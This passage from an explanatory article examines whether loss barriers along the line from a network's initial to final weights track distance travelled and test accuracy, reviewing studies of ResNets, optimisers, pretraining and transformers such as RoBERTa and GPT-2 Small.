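The counterexample is real but small, since the two larger distances differ by only 17%. In their optimiser experiments, Lucas and colleagues compared distances of around 10 with distances above 300. Vlaar and Frankle also call the curve at 0.01 a barrier in the text but a plateau in their summary table. If it was a plateau, the loss never rose and the case against Lucas and colleagues is much weaker.

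However, other results from Lucas and colleagues support the doubt. Among their ResNets trained with SGD and batch normalisation, the loss rose along the line for 38% at a learning rate of 0.003, 6% at 0.03 and 35% at 0.3. Higher rates generally move the weights further, so a simple effect of distance should have made this share increase more steadily.

The best evidence that long steps cause barriers is still Lucas and colleagues' experiment, which combined SGD's directions with Adam's step sizes. But long steps change more than the distance the weights travel. Tao and colleagues compared ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that those with irregular curves, which were trained with a high learning rate or with Adam, had biases spread more widely around zero. Large biases can distort the mixtures, as in the explanation of the error plateau. They did not change the biases alone to see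 whether the rise disappeared, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Distance is therefore only a rough indicator of a barrier. A network that has barely moved will probably have a smooth curve, but one that has moved a long way may or may not have a barrier.

### How one set of experiments can mislead

Smoother curves went with better networks in the pretraining and restart experiments, but with worse networks in the experiments that varied the amount of data. Of the nine rows in the first table with no barrier or lower barriers, three have better accuracy than their comparison and six have worse. The rows are not a random sample of training methods, so the six worse results do not mean that smooth curves are a bad sign.

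Pretraining and training on fewer images both make the curve smoother, but only pretraining improves test accuracy. Pretraining supplies useful features and also puts the start of the line close to its end. Using fewer images makes the training data easier to fit but gives the network less to learn from. If we don't know how a network was trained, we can't tell from a smooth curve whether its test accuracy is 80% or 92.6%.

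Later work still links the shape of the line to test accuracy. *Seq-to-Final* (2024), a benchmark for adapting models to data that changes over time, plotted test accuracy along the line from the initial weights to the final model. When the last change in the data was a swap of labels, the best methods had smooth S-shaped curves in every architecture tested. This pattern may be dependable for that benchmark, but Vlaar and Frankle's experiments are a reason not to extend it to other kinds of change.

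A network's weights contain a lot of information about its accuracy, but a plot along one line leaves out most of it. Lim and colleagues trained 10,000 small ResNets with varied settings, then trained other models to predict each network's CIFAR-10 test accuracy from its weights. The best predictor explained about 98% of the variation among networks it had not seen.

### Transformers

Vlaar and Frankle studied image classifiers and small fully connected networks, mostly trained with SGD. They proposed testing attention-based models next, because transformers usually need adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and Adam often produces irregular curves in image networks.

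The tests on transformers so far are small. Lucas and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer language model, on Esperanto text for one epoch from each of two random starts. The loss fell steadily along the line from each start to each solution. Tao and colleagues report that their findings also held for a pretrained RoBERTa on news classification. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) had used such curves to compare fine-tuning with training from scratch. Vlaar and Frankle cite it for the view that pretraining makes optimisation simpler.

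*Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) measured the loss on new tasks along the line from random to pretrained weights, before any fine-tuning. For most tasks, the loss was far higher and changed more sharply near the pretrained end. Yet developers start from pretrained weights because they adapt well, so the loss at the start of fine-tuning is a poor guide to the final result.

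*Extra-Merge* (2026) found a more useful signal on much shorter lines, between neighbouring checkpoints of the language model GPT-2 Small. Validation loss along these lines was U-shaped, with a midpoint well below both ends. The paper suggests that training bounces between the walls of a valley, much as in stochastic weight averaging. Between averaged checkpoints, the loss fell steadily instead. These curves directly show where a better model lies on the line, which is different from using the line's shape to judge the endpoint.

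None of these studies trained a transformer in many different ways and compared the shape of the curve with the test results each time. The link between the two is still untested for transformers on the scale of Vlaar and Frankle's experiments.
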